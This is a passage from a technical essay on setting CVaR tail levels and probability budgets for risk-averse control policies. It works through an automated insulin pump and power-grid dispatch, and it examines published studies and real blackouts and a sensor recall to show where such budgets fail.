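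A limit on the pooled tail gives individuals much less protection than it seems to. Suppose a patient, or a type of patient, accounts for a share p of all the days. An adversary can use a factor of 1/p to make every day come from that patient, which leaves the rest of its budget for bad luck. By the alpha/eta rule, for alpha no larger than p,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(\text{all days})\le z\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha/p}(\text{that patient's days})\le z$$

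With 100 patients and a pooled level of 1%, alpha/p is 100%, so the pooled limit applies only to each patient's average over all days. A policy could leave one patient with 59 minutes of dangerous lows every day and still meet a pooled limit of 60 minutes. If children are a tenth of the patients, the same limit applies to their average over the worst 10% of their days.

The Keramati study's three virtual adults had very different numbers of severe episodes. With random exploration, adult 003 had about two-thirds of the total, and the pooled rate of 5.6% is not representative of any of them.

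The designer should therefore compute CVaR separately for each virtual patient and then decide how many patients may exceed the limit. This requires enough patients as well as enough simulated days. If virtual patients were a random sample of future users, we could be 79% confident that the worst-off of 30 does at least as badly as 95% of users. With the 300 patients in the full version of the diabetes simulator, we could be 95% confident that the worst-off does at least as badly as 99% of users. But the simulator's developers built those patients from a model of physiology, so the patients may not represent everyone who will wear the pump.

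### One full choice for an insulin controller

Suppose a maker of automated insulin pumps has a criterion for blood-glucose lows lasting over an hour and also wants to limit the milder, more frequent ones. All figures in this example except the clinical limits are assumed.

The loss measures harm as the number of minutes glucose spends below 54 mg/dL in an episode. Each episode runs from noon to noon so that no night is split between two episodes. The count uses the simulator's true glucose value because a sensor can read falsely low. The maker applies the clinical limit of 1% of the time, or 14.4 minutes a day, to the worst days instead of the average.

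The maker chooses a tail level of 5%, or about 18 days a year for each patient. A two-week clinic review contains 0.7 such days on average, so doctors can still compare the claim with their patients' data. If CVaR at 5% is at most 14.4 minutes, no more than 5% of days can exceed 14.4 minutes, and no more than 1% can reach 72 minutes.

In the simulator, 10% of days include a meal or exercise session that the user doesn't announce to the pump. The maker collects one day's diary from each of 400 users and finds 64 such days, or 16%. The exact 95% interval extends to 20%, twice the simulator's rate, so the probability factor is 2.

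*Training level.* This is 5%/2 = 2.5%.

If the loss counted only low glucose, the best policy would be to give no insulin. The maker therefore minimises the time above 180 mg/dL, subject to a limit of 14.4 minutes on CVaR at 2.5%. One way to train for this is to penalise breaking the limit and raise the penalty until the policy complies, but this can be difficult in practice. Keramati and colleagues could not get a published method for maximising the average under a CVaR limit to work, even on their simplest task.

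To see the cost, suppose that lows occur only on days with an unannounced meal or exercise, and that their length on those days follows an exponential distribution. The maker trains four policies:

| Training objective | Average low on an unannounced day | CVaR at 5% | CVaR at 2.5% | CVaR at 0.5% | Share of day above 180 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 12 min | 20.3 min | 28.6 min | 47.9 min | 20% |
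| Tail level 5% | 7.5 min | 12.7 min | 17.9 min | 30.0 min | 22% |
| Tail level 2.5% | 5.5 min | 9.3 min | 13.1 min | 22.0 min | 24% |
| Tail level 0.5% | 3.3 min | 5.6 min | 7.9 min | 13.2 min | 30% |

The policy trained on the average spends 1.2 minutes a day below 54 mg/dL, so it would easily pass the usual clinical test. The policy trained at 5% meets the maker's limit if the simulator is right. If unannounced days are twice as common, its CVaR at 5% rises to 17.9 minutes, which exceeds the limit. The policy trained at 2.5% meets the limit in both cases. It also meets the clinical recommendation of spending less than 25% of the time above 180 mg/dL.

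Compared with the policy trained at 5%, it adds 29 minutes a day of high glucose and removes 0.2 minutes a day of dangerous lows, a ratio of 144 to 1. Moving to 0.5% adds nearly 400 minutes of high glucose for each minute of lows avoided. These ratios halve if unannounced days really are twice as common. A clinician has to judge whether the trade-off is worthwhile, because an hour at 200 mg/dL and a minute at 50 mg/dL do very different kinds of damage.

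The factor of 2 covers the average user. Someone who exercises every day and never tells the pump has a factor of 10, which would require the 0.5% policy, under which users spend 30% of the day in high glucose. Imposing that policy on everyone would be unreasonable. The maker can instead give virtual patients different habits and let the policy adapt to what it observes, just as a grid designer can include weather in the nominal model.

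The chosen policy's true CVaR is 13.1 minutes, and the maker requires a one-sided 95% upper confidence limit below 14.4 minutes. The policy would pass about half the time with 4,000 simulated days and 90% of the time with 12,600. Testing each of 300 virtual patients separately for 12,600 days would take 3.8 million days in total, and about 30 patients would still fail by chance even if all had the same acceptable risk. For a 90% chance that all 300 pass, the maker needs about 37,000 days per patient, or 11 million in total.

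## Power-grid control: voltage, dispatch and line outages

Researchers have tested CVaR on simulated grids at tail levels from 1% to 50%, and none of the studies below derives its level from a reliability standard. A 10% level in one study is not comparable with 10% in another, because some studies average over the worst minutes, some over the worst hours and some over the worst weeks.

### Keeping voltage within limits

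A distribution grid carries power from the high-voltage network to homes, and its voltage should stay close to a nominal value, often within 5%. Solar panels push the voltage up at midday. Their inverters, the devices that connect them to the grid, can bring it back toward that value by supplying or absorbing *reactive power*, which shifts voltage without delivering energy.

Lin, Liu and Zhu (2021), in *Risk-Aware Learning for Scalable Voltage Optimization in Distribution Grids*, trained a neural network to choose these settings on a standard test feeder with 123 buses (connection points), six of which have solar inverters. They first used a central solver with complete data to find the best settings for each of the 14,400 minutes in ten days of real readings. The network then learned to imitate the solver using only local measurements and a broadcast from the head of the feeder. Its training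 objective was the average imitation error plus a weighted CVaR penalty at a tail level of 20%, which they chose by hand.

The choice of loss mattered more than the use of CVaR. When Lin and colleagues penalised only the CVaR of the imitation error, the largest voltage deviation on two test days was 5.57% or 5.64%, depending on the training algorithm, compared with 5.65% without a penalty. Also penalising the CVaR of the voltage deviation reduced the largest deviation to about 5.3%, still above 5%.

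A weighted penalty also gives less protection than its tail level suggests. If both terms use the same loss and the penalty has weight λ, then

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[Z]+\lambda\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)}{1+\lambda}=\max_{\xi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1+\lambda\xi}{1+\lambda}\,Z\right],\qquad 0\le\xi\le\tfrac{1}{\alpha},\quad \mathbb{E}[\xi]=1$$

At a tail level of 20% and a weight of 1, the adversary can make a bad minute at most three times as likely, not five times, and can't make any minute less than half as likely. The tail consists of single minutes from eight training days, and neighbouring minutes are similar, so the worst fifth may come from a few afternoons.

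Voltage limits more often take the form of a chance constraint. In *Modeling, Prediction and Risk Management of Distribution System Voltages*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) allow the voltage at each bus to be too high in at most 5% of cases and too low in at most 5%. They buy the cheapest reactive power that meets these limits, given solar and demand forecasts. They tested the method on feeders of 33 and 123 buses, with hourly data from 2011 to 2014.

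The conventional approach forecasts the power at every bus and calculates the voltages from that. Three versions of it underestimated the risk and exceeded the 5% limit at many buses between 10:00 and 15:00. Forecasting the uncertain part of each bus's voltage directly, with a distribution that need not be normal, kept the risk below or close to 5% at 13:00, the hour Gao and colleagues examined most closely. This cost slightly more because the other methods had bought too little.

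Gao and colleagues also give a version that replaces each chance constraint with a CVaR limit at the same level. For a normally distributed voltage, that widens the safety margin from 1.64 to 2.06 standard deviations and cuts the chance of a violation from 5% to about 2%. The extra margin would have absorbed some of the forecasting error, but only by luck, because its size isn't based on that error.

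### Scheduling for shortages and failures

A *microgrid* is a small local grid with its own generators and storage. In *Cooperative Energy Scheduling of Multi-Microgrids Based on Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained policies for three microgrids that share a 900 kW connection to the main grid. If their combined shortfall exceeds that limit, some customers lose power. Each episode covers one week in hourly steps. The tail level is 10%, and the only support for that choice is a comparison with 50%.

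| Training objective | Cost of the week (yuan) | CVaR of unserved demand (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 173,537 | 471 |
| Tail level 50% | 175,953 | 163 |
| Tail level 10% | 176,677 | 73 |

The 10% policy's CVaR was 84.5% lower than the 50% policy's, and its cost was 1.8% higher. It reduced the CVaR by charging batteries and running gas turbines in the afternoon, before the evening peak. If the table reports the 50% policy's CVaR at the 50% level, that policy's CVaR at the 10% level is at least as high, so the gap between the two policies may be wider than the table shows.

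Two features of the design weaken the link to an adversary's budget of 10. Zhang and colleagues generated 1,000 random scenarios and reduced them to 20 for training by grouping similar ones. Standard grouping methods replace each group with its average, which smooths out the extreme weeks that CVaR is meant to cover. Also, at every hour the learning signal uses the worst 10% of outcomes that may still follow, regardless of what has happened so far. The CVaR of the whole week needs a tail level that changes as the week unfolds.

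*Preventive Energy Management for Distribution Systems Under Uncertain Events* (Anam, Vu and Zhang, 2024) addresses the risk of equipment failure. Before an extreme event, the policy sets generation, storage and the amount of load to serve. The paper applies it to a ship's power network and a 30-bus test grid. Each of the ship's 14 power converters has an assumed failure probability between 2.5% and 7.5%. The converters can fail in 16,384 combinations, so Anam and colleagues keep only those with a probability of at least 0.0005.

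That filter removes most of the tail. If the converters fail independently, it keeps every combination of one or two failures and drops every combination of three or more, which together have a probability of 3.3%. If more failures mean more lost load, the worst 3% of cases are all absent from training. No probability budget can restore them, because their nominal probability is now zero. The paper doesn't state a tail level, but any level below about 3% would have been meaningless here.

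The loss in this study is also unusual because it measures how far the load served in a scenario falls below the policy's own average. A policy that serves half the load in every scenario would therefore have zero loss. The training reward includes the load served, which counteracts this, but the CVaR figure alone doesn't distinguish a reliable policy from a uniformly poor one. For comparison, Anam and colleagues solved the same problem with conventional optimisation, which served slightly more load but took 15.2 seconds on the 30-bus grid, against 1.9 for the trained policy.

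### Seventeen years of wind and demand

*Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes* (Khojaste, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative test because it compares CVaR with chance constraints on the same system. Thirteen gas plants with 21 GW of capacity back up offshore wind. Each hour the policy raises or lowers output by 1.5 GW or leaves it unchanged. The nominal model divides *net demand*, the demand left after wind, into four levels with probabilities that vary over the day and year. Khojaste and colleagues fitted it to records from 2006 to 2020. A unit of unserved demand costs 30 times as much as a unit of gas generation.

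The tail here is the worst 10% or 1% of hours in the long run. Minimising over the policy and the loss level w together is hard because the policy changes how often each hourly cost occurs. After a day, a commercial solver had still not proved that its answer was within 17% of the optimum. Khojaste and colleagues instead set w to each possible hourly cost in turn and solve the linear program that remains. They prove that one of these costs is always an optimal w, so the search finds the true minimum.

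They then ran each policy through 17 years of records. The table separates each policy's yearly figures for the fitting years from those for the three later years. The costs include the penalty for unserved demand.

| Policy | Unserved, 2006–2020 (GWh) | Unserved, 2021–2023 (GWh) | Cost change, 2006–2020 | Cost change, 2021–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average cost | 4,251 | 3,239 | – | – |
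| CVaR, worst 10% of hours | 2,635 | 293 | +13.7% | +0.2% |
| CVaR, worst 1% of hours | 1,101 | 31 | +37.8% | +23.6% |
| Limit on average unserved demand | 3,322 | 1,050 | +2.6% | −9.5% |
| Shortage in at most 0.5% of hours | 3,321 | 1,675 | +1.7% | −6.9% |
| No two short hours in a row | 3,518 | 812 | +4.1% | −9.0% |

In the fitted years, each megawatt-hour of unserved demand that CVaR avoided at the 10% level added about 130 times the fuel price of a megawatt-hour to the total cost, compared with about 40 times for the limit on average unserved demand. CVaR looks expensive partly because its objective gives no weight to hours outside the tail, and so doesn't reward saving fuel in them. Choosing the cheapest of the policies with the lowest CVaR, as Rigter and colleagues recommend, might reduce this added cost.

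The results reverse in the later years. The average-cost policy left 3.6 times as much demand unserved per year as in the earlier years, and CVaR at 10% removed 91% of that unserved demand for almost no extra cost. All three constraints recovered their cost. Three years is a small sample, but these are the only years in the table that were not in the model's data.

The limits also failed to hold on real data. The policy trained to keep average unserved demand within 43.8 GWh a year left an average of 257 GWh, nearly six times the limit. It exceeded the limit by a wide margin even in the fitted years. The likely cause is the four-level model of net demand, which flattens the peaks.

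When the tail is made up of individual hours, ten scattered hours of shortage count the same as a ten-hour blackout. Khojaste and colleagues therefore also tried a rule against two consecutive hours of shortage, which requires the policy to keep count of the hours already short. They also applied CVaR to a hydropower reservoir, with the worst 50% and 10% of weeks as the tail. The more cautious policies burn gas while the lake is still fairly full, to save water for a dry spell. At high lake levels in wet months, however, small changes in level produce large changes in these policies' output. Khojaste and colleagues suspect numerical sensitivity, and a dispatcher would struggle to trust such a schedule.

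### Opponents that cut lines or corrupt data

RTE, which runs France's high-voltage grid, organises contests called Learning to Run a Power Network. Contestants submit policies that operate a simulated grid in five-minute steps, mainly by rerouting power within substations and adjusting generators. In the robustness track of 2020, an opponent disconnected one of ten chosen lines about once a day, for four hours. Loïc Omnes, Antoine Marot and Benjamin Donnot of RTE described this opponent and found that some policies trained against it learned to act before an attack came.

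This budget limits the number of outages but doesn't specify their probability, so it has no tail level of its own. A tail level can be calculated if the real outage rate is known. For example, if each of the ten lines trips once a year, an outage occurs on 2.7% of days. An opponent that causes one every day, picking lines evenly, multiplies the probability of such a day by 37. For one-day episodes, CVaR at 2.7% covers this opponent. If the opponent always picks the most damaging line, the factor is 365 and the tail level is 0.27%. Over a week of daily outages, the factor is about 10¹¹ even when the opponent picks lines evenly, which is too large for any usable tail level to cover.

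The contest can also be milder than an adversary with a probability budget. Its opponent never takes out two lines at once, but the adversary may do so if the nominal model includes days with double outages. A policy can therefore do well in the contest and still fail when a storm brings down two lines together.

Amiri's (2026) preprint, *Robust Adversarial Training for Sequential Decision Making in Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems*, presents RADAR, a training method that limits the size of an attack. Its adversary makes small changes to what the policy observes or to how the system behaves. The changes must respect physics and safety limits, and a learned model predicts their effects over time. Amiri reports up to 35% higher worst-case reward and over 80% fewer safety violations than strong alternatives, but these figures cover lane-keeping for cars and voltage control together, so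 they don't show how much the grid controller gained.

| Work | What the budget limits | Tail level |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Probability of a minute, softened by the average term | Milder than 20% |
| Gao and colleagues | Share of violations at each bus, with no adversary | 5%, for VaR or CVaR |
| Zhang and colleagues | Probability of what may still follow in the week | 10%, only roughly |
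| Anam and colleagues | Probability of a failure combination | Not stated |
| Khojaste and colleagues | Long-run share of an hour or week | 1% to 50% |
| RTE's opponent | Number of lines out | None in general |
| Amiri | Size of the change to data or dynamics | None |

### CVaR, chance constraints and the N-1 rule

None of these studies compares CVaR with the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any one component. An invented example shows how they differ. A city needs 1,000 MW all day, and two lines can each bring in 600 MW. A local gas plant can cover part of the demand for an extra $20 per MWh, but it must be running before anything fails. A tripped line stays out for four hours.

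On a calm day there is a 0.1% chance that one line trips. On a storm day there is a 4% chance that one line trips and a further 0.2% chance that both do. The year has 20 storm days, and the dispatcher applies each rule to each day's forecast. The CVaR limit is 200 MWh of unserved demand.

| Rule | Gas on a calm day (MW) | Gas on a storm day (MW) | Extra cost per year | Unserved demand per year (MWh) |
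|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most a 5% chance of shortage | 0 | 0 | $0 | 1,990 |
| At most a 1% chance of shortage | 0 | 400 | $3.8m | 650 |
| CVaR at 5% | 0 | 370 | $3.6m | 750 |
| CVaR at 0.5% | 150 | 875 | $33m | 365 |
| N-1 | 400 | 400 | $70m | 96 |

On a storm day, a chance constraint with any limit between 0.2% and 4.2% gives 400 MW, and any looser limit gives none. Here a well-chosen limit does about as well as CVaR at 5%, but a dispatcher who set the limit at 5% out of habit would get no protection.

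CVaR at 0.5% is the only rule in the table that prepares for the loss of both lines. It cuts the resulting shortage from 4,000 MWh to 500 MWh, while the N-1 rule leaves a shortage of 2,400 MWh.

The N-1 rule gives the most protection on ordinary days but adds cost every day of the year. Compared with the 1% chance constraint, it costs about $120,000 for each megawatt-hour it saves, while Britain's three-hour reliability standard rests on a value of about £17,000 per megawatt-hour. However, the rule doesn't depend on the assumed 0.1% trip probability being right. If a line trips on 0.5% of calm days, the chance constraint still schedules nothing and loses about 2,800 MWh a year on those days, while the N-1 schedule loses nothing. Where the probabilities are doubtful, an operator can keep the N-1 rule as a fixed constraint on the policy and use CVaR for the multiple failures that the rule doesn't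 cover.

### One day of lost load in ten years

The North American limit of one day of lost load in ten years is a rate of about 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ per day, and the matching budget is about 3,650. In a 10,000-day simulation, a dispatch policy exactly at this limit would lose load on fewer than three days on average, and about one such simulation in 15 would include no lost load.

Unserved energy is a poor training loss here because it is zero on almost every day. A better loss is the *deficit* at the tightest hour of the day, which is demand minus available capacity in megawatts. The deficit is negative when there is spare capacity and positive when customers lose power, so the policy also learns from near misses. Assume that the deficit has a day-to-day standard deviation of 1,000 MW and that we are choosing the policy's average spare capacity at the tightest hour.

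#### A larger alpha and a limit on milder days

If the deficit follows a normal distribution, 3,456 MW of average spare capacity gives one day of lost load in ten years. The same policy has a CVaR at 5% of −1,393 MW, so its worst 5% of days still have 1,393 MW to spare on average. The designer can therefore train at 5% and require a CVaR of −1,393 MW or lower. In 10,000 days, 500 lie in this tail, and the standard error of the estimate is only about 25 MW. At the one-day-in-ten-years level, the formula gives a standard error of about 200 MW, but it isn't reliable with only three tail days.

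These results depend on the assumption of a normal distribution. Suppose that on 0.5% of days, about two a year, a cold snap raises demand and disables plants at the same time, cutting spare capacity by 2,500 MW. These cold snaps raise the average over the worst 5% of days by only 93 MW. If the designer adds 93 MW, the policy meets the limit again but loses load about once in three years.

#### Simulating more of the stressed days

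The designer can instead use importance sampling, with 5,000 cold-snap days and 5,000 ordinary ones. Each simulated cold day then stands for one day in a million. If the worst days are all cold ones, the required tail level becomes

$$\frac{2.7\times10^{-4}}{0.005}\approx 5.5\%$$

of the cold days. The adversary uses a factor of 200 to make the cold snap certain and has about 18 left for bad luck within it. The tail now holds about 270 simulated days, and the customary 5% turns out to be nearly right, provided that it applies to cold days alone.

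| Method | Average spare capacity (MW) | Days of lost load |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR at 5% of all days, normal shape assumed | 3,549 | One in 3 years |
| Frequency of lost load, estimated from stressed days | 4,133 | One in 10 years |
| CVaR at 5.5% of cold days, kept at zero or below | 4,524 | One in 25 years |

The CVaR requirement is stricter than the standard, so a designer who needs to meet only the one-in-ten frequency can save about 390 MW by estimating that frequency directly from the stressed sample.

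This method assumes that the designer knows which days are dangerous. If none of the 5,000 ordinary days loses load, the designer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the loss rate on ordinary days is below about 6 × 10⁻⁴, which is more than twice the whole allowance. Showing that ordinary days use no more than a tenth of the allowance takes about 110,000 of them with no loss of load. These days don't have to be used in training, so the main requirement is computing time.

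It also assumes that the recorded number of cold days reflects their true frequency. If ten years of records contain 18, the exact 95% interval for the expected number runs from about 11 to 28. At the upper end, 0.78% of days are cold, and the tail level within those days falls from 5.5% to 3.5%. Cold days tend to come in spells, so the real uncertainty is wider than this interval.

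## Real disturbances that the budget does not cover

The simulator used in the cold-snap calculation already produces cold snaps, so the only uncertainty was how often they occur, which a probability budget is suited to handle. The blackouts and the sensor recall described here came from other errors in the designers' assumptions, and a smaller alpha would have helped little.

### An event missing from the model

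Mainland Spain and Portugal lost all electricity at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. According to the trade site Digital Substation, Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand and took 16 hours to restore supply, while Portugal lost 5,900 MW and took 12 hours. The *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, calls it the first blackout of its kind because it involved excessive voltage. The panel found no single root cause.

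Voltage rises when a grid has surplus reactive power, which generators normally absorb. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, so they did not respond to rising voltage and absorbed less whenever their output fell. Some conventional power stations also did not fully follow their reactive-power instructions. Operators had to manually switch on shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, and at 12:32 only about 58% of that capacity was connected. Spain also let its 400 kV network run at up to 435 kV (420 kV in Portugal), leaving little room before plants disconnected to protect themselves.

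At 12:32:57, 355 MW of generation tripped in Granada. Another 727 MW tripped in Badajoz nineteen seconds later, and 928 MW across five provinces one second after that. Each trip left the grid absorbing less reactive power, so the voltage rose and more plants tripped. By 12:33:21 the lines to France and Morocco had disconnected.

Automatic load shedding, which cuts off customers when the frequency falls, operated in both countries but could not stop the collapse. It compensates for lost generation by reducing demand, but lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, so reducing demand tends to raise the already high voltage further.

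A simulator that only balances megawatts, like the one Khojaste and colleagues fitted to wind and demand records, does not model voltage. It therefore gives a blackout caused by voltage problems a nominal probability of zero, which no budget can raise. Training at a smaller alpha could even do harm by teaching the policy to cut demand, which always helps in such a simulator but may not on a real grid.

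Balkan Green Energy News' *ENTSO-E publishes final report on 2025 Spain-Portugal blackout* reports that the blackout happened on a typical spring day, with solar output similar to the days before and wind within its recent range. Sampling more storms or cold snaps would therefore not have picked out that day. The voltage, however, had varied noticeably since 10:30. A designer can look for gaps like this by replaying recorded days, including near misses, and comparing every measured quantity with the range the simulator produces. If the simulator leaves out a quantity, that omission needs an explanation.

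The best reply is to add the missing physics, here the voltage and the relays that disconnect plants.

### Failures with a shared cause

If two generating units each fail in 1% of hours, a simulator that treats their failures as independent will have both fail in the same hour 0.01% of the time. But if both units burn gas from one pipeline and fail only when the pipeline does, they fail together in 1% of hours, 100 times as often. An adversary with a budget of 20 can raise the simulator's probability only to 0.2%. That budget covers the real rate of joint failure only if the shared supply causes no more than about 19% of each unit's failures.

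Larger groups are much worse. The table assumes that one failure in ten has a shared cause that disables every unit at once.

| Units failing in the same hour | If independent | With the shared cause | Ratio | Most that a budget of 20 allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.11% | 11 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.10% | 1,000 | 0.002% |
| 4 | 0.000001% | 0.10% | 100,000 | 0.00002% |

Each unit still fails in 1% of hours, so its own record looks as expected. A designer who fitted a ratio to each unit separately would conclude that no budget was necessary. The problem shows up only in the count of joint failures. In ten years of hourly records, we would expect both units of a pair to be out for about nine hours if they failed independently, and for about 95 hours with the shared cause in the table.

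Britain's blackout of 9 August 2019 began when lightning struck a transmission line north of London. Protective equipment cleared the fault in under a tenth of a second. The *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019), by NESO's predecessor, National Grid ESO, gives the losses that followed.

| Stage | Generation lost (MW) | Running total (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Small generators, at the strike | 150 | 150 |
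| Hornsea offshore wind farm | 737 | 887 |
| Little Barford power station, steam turbine | 244 | 1,131 |
| More small generators, as the frequency fell fast | 350 | 1,481 |
| Little Barford, first gas turbine | 210 | 1,691 |
| Little Barford, second gas turbine | 187 | 1,878 |

The operator was holding enough automatic reserve for a loss of 1,000 MW, the largest single source then running. The losses in the first second exceeded that. They also made the frequency fall fast enough to trip a protective setting on older small generators, which increased the shortfall. Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020) reports a further loss of 200 MW when the frequency reached 49 Hz, probably also from small generators, and a total of at least 1,990 MW lost before automatic disconnection of customers began.

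Independent failures can't plausibly explain even this single coincidence. If Hornsea and the Little Barford turbine each tripped at random five times a year, they would trip within a second of each other about once in 630,000 years.

In Texas in February 2021, cold froze equipment at power stations, gas wells and gas processing plants, so stations that could still run were short of fuel. The grid operator ordered power cuts that reached 20,000 MW, and some of them disconnected gas facilities, which reduced the fuel supply further. More than 4.5 million people lost power.

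The best remedy is to model the cause itself in the simulator. If the simulator interrupts the pipeline in 0.1% of hours and disables every unit that depends on it, a budget of 20 covers interruptions in up to 2% of hours, however many units fail together. Likewise, if the simulator includes the British relays' settings, the second wave of losses follows automatically from the first and uses none of the budget.

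### A sensor that reads low all day

In November 2025 Abbott told users to stop wearing certain FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors because their readings were too low. According to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault by 7 January 2026. The agency put the recall in its most serious class. *FDA flags Abbott glucose sensors after deaths, injuries* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that about 3 million sensors were affected in the United States and cites a manufacturing problem.

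Many simulators treat sensor error as independent noise at each reading. If each error has a standard deviation of 10 mg/dL, the average error over a day's 288 readings has a standard deviation of only 0.6 mg/dL, because high and low errors mostly cancel. Under this model, a sensor that averages 30 mg/dL low over a day is 51 standard deviations from the mean, and no usable budget makes that likely.

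The FDA warns that people who trust such a sensor may eat too much carbohydrate, or skip or delay insulin. A pump dosing from the same sensor would hold back insulin automatically. The pump maker in the clinical example has a tail limit only for low glucose, so its tail measure would improve while patients' glucose rose. The pump maker therefore needs a second tail limit for dangerously high glucose.

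A size limit covers a steady bias better than a probability budget does, but only if the limit is at least as large as the bias. A limit fitted to data from healthy sensors will be too small.

Because the fault is steady, a few independent measurements can find it. The FDA tells patients to use a blood glucose meter when the sensor's readings don't match their symptoms or expectations. Suppose a sensor and a meter normally disagree with a standard deviation of 15 mg/dL. Three comparisons taken hours apart, with an alarm when their average difference exceeds 17 mg/dL in either direction, would catch about 93% of sensors that read 30 mg/dL low and wrongly flag 5% of good ones. A pump could prompt the patient for these checks. The simulator should also include faulty sensors whose bias lasts for the sensor's whole life, because the budget can only multiply the probability of faults that the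 simulator already contains.

### Errors that persist from step to step

Drift is an intermediate case between fresh noise and a fixed bias. Suppose each reading keeps 90% of the previous reading's error and adds a little new noise, with the same 10 mg/dL standard deviation for any single reading. The day's average error then has a standard deviation of 2.5 mg/dL. It is more than 5 mg/dL too low on 2.4% of days, while the chance in the simulator with fresh noise is about 10⁻¹⁷. A designer who compared only the distribution of single readings would find no difference between the two. Comparing the correlation between successive errors in the field and in the simulator would reveal the drift.

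Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, tested policies against an attacker that perturbs their observations. The perturbations are linked over time because each can differ from the previous one only by a limited amount, which grows with the size of earlier perturbations. The tests simulated a ball robot and a car, each either circling a hazard or running between two safety boundaries. The table gives the average safety cost per episode, where lower is better. The first results column is for ordinary training with no attack, and the others are for four kinds of training under the linked attack.

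| Task | Ordinary, no attack | Ordinary | Random noise | Unlinked attacks | TCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circle | 7.8 | 75.4 | 72.8 | 25.3 | 3.8 |
| Ball, run | 4.6 | 241.5 | 140.4 | 29.3 | 1.6 |
| Car, circle | 0.2 | 2.7 | 38.4 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Car, run | 0.0 | 30.8 | 34.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

On the ball's run task, the policy trained on random noise had a cost of 0 with no attack and 0.2 under random noise, but 140 under linked errors. Passing a test with fresh noise was almost no evidence that the policy could handle errors that accumulate.

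TCRL trains a network to estimate the worst safety cost that bounded errors can cause over the rest of the episode, and keeps that estimate below the limit. It had the lowest cost in all four tasks, though on the car's circle task the difference from ordinary training (2.4 against 2.7) is well within the spread between runs. The comparison also favours TCRL, because Xu and colleagues built the linked attacker from the same kind of cost estimate. In three of the tasks, TCRL earned clearly more reward under attack than without it, by 18% in the car's run task. The attacker was meant to lower the reward, so it was probably not the strongest one available. Xu and colleagues' formulas are also inconsistent, because the definition of the worst-case cost takes the largest future cost but the training target takes the smallest.

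The experiment also does not prove that linked errors are inherently worse. Every attacker had the same limit on the size of an error, so an unlinked attacker could have chosen any of the linked sequences. Where the linked attack did more damage, the unlinked attackers were not the best possible. On the car's circle task, an unlinked attack that aims to maximise cost did far more harm to the ordinary policy than the linked attack did (25.6 against 2.7).

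In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) found that the training settings that produce the strongest attacker against one policy are often ineffective against another, so a test with few attackers can make a policy look more robust than it is. Andam et al. trained 2,328 attackers against each policy, while earlier work typically used 30 to 200. A designer should therefore train new attackers for every candidate policy instead of reusing the ones from training.

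Andam and colleagues' training method applies importance sampling to episodes the learner has already collected. The importance weights multiply over time and can grow very large, so the method computes them over short windows of an episode. A method like this can miss drift that builds up over more than one window, which matters for a sensor that someone wears for two weeks.

### Protection against attacks and natural change

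Engineers who train a policy against size-bounded attacks usually hope it will also withstand ordinary wear, weather and modelling error. There is little evidence that it does, because most studies test policies against the same kind of attack used in training.

The random-noise test of Xu and colleagues comes closer to natural conditions. Training against unlinked attacks lowered the safety cost under random noise from 7.2 to 0.4 on the ball's circle task, from 5.2 to 0 on its run, and from 54.5 to 0 on the car's run. On the car's circle task it raised the cost from 0.2 to 3.3, and the policy was less safe even with no disturbance. Policies trained this way also earned between 6% and 31% less reward in undisturbed runs than ordinarily trained ones. The noise stayed within the limit used in training, and none of the runs changed the robot's mass, the behaviour of its motors or the friction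 of the floor.

Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025) apply the limit to the policy's actions instead of its observations in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*. They say the executed action may differ from the intended one because of control errors, outside disturbances and the gap between simulator and reality. Whether a bound on that difference covers a natural change depends on how the change scales.

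Suppose a designer trains an insulin pump's controller against dose errors of up to 0.5 units, and a patient who starts exercising more becomes 20% more sensitive to insulin. This acts roughly like adding 20% to every dose. On a 2-unit dose that is 0.4 units, which is within the limit. On an 8-unit mealtime dose it is 1.6 units, more than three times the limit, and large doses are the more dangerous ones. A limit of 20% of the dose would cover both cases, but it would not cover a fully blocked tube, where the error is the whole dose.

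The designer should list each natural change, calculate the error it causes in the units of the limit, and check the largest case. If a change can't be expressed as such an error, it is more direct to vary the physical parameter in the simulator.

### Policies that change their own conditions

A controller can change the disturbances it meets, and so can the people who rely on it. The budgets so far do not cover these changes because they are all based on comparing the simulator with a fixed real world.

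The Iberian blackout provides an example of this. Before the collapse, Spanish and French operators were fighting oscillations, which are slow swings of power and frequency across the network. The measures they had agreed on worked, but ENTSO-E reports that these also raised the voltage, within the permitted range, by reducing the load on the lines. Low voltage during the oscillations had also forced operators to disconnect shunt reactors, and some were still disconnected when operators needed them. A policy trained only on records of oscillations would learn only the benefit of these measures.

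An insulin pump can change how its users behave. In the clinical example, the maker assumed that 10% of days include an unannounced meal or exercise session, and trained with enough budget for 20%. If the pump works so well that people stop announcing their meals, the share might reach 30%. Under the same exponential assumption, CVaR at 5% for the chosen policy would then rise to 15.4 minutes, above the limit of 14.4. The diaries that justified the budget predate the pump, so they could not contain this effect.

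The maker can detect a rise in the share of unannounced days with a small set of diaries from users of the new pump. Among 50 user-days, ten or more would be unannounced only about 2.5% of the time if the share were still 10%, and 96% of the time if it had reached 30%. Releasing the pump to a few hundred people first lets the maker check this before most users depend on it.

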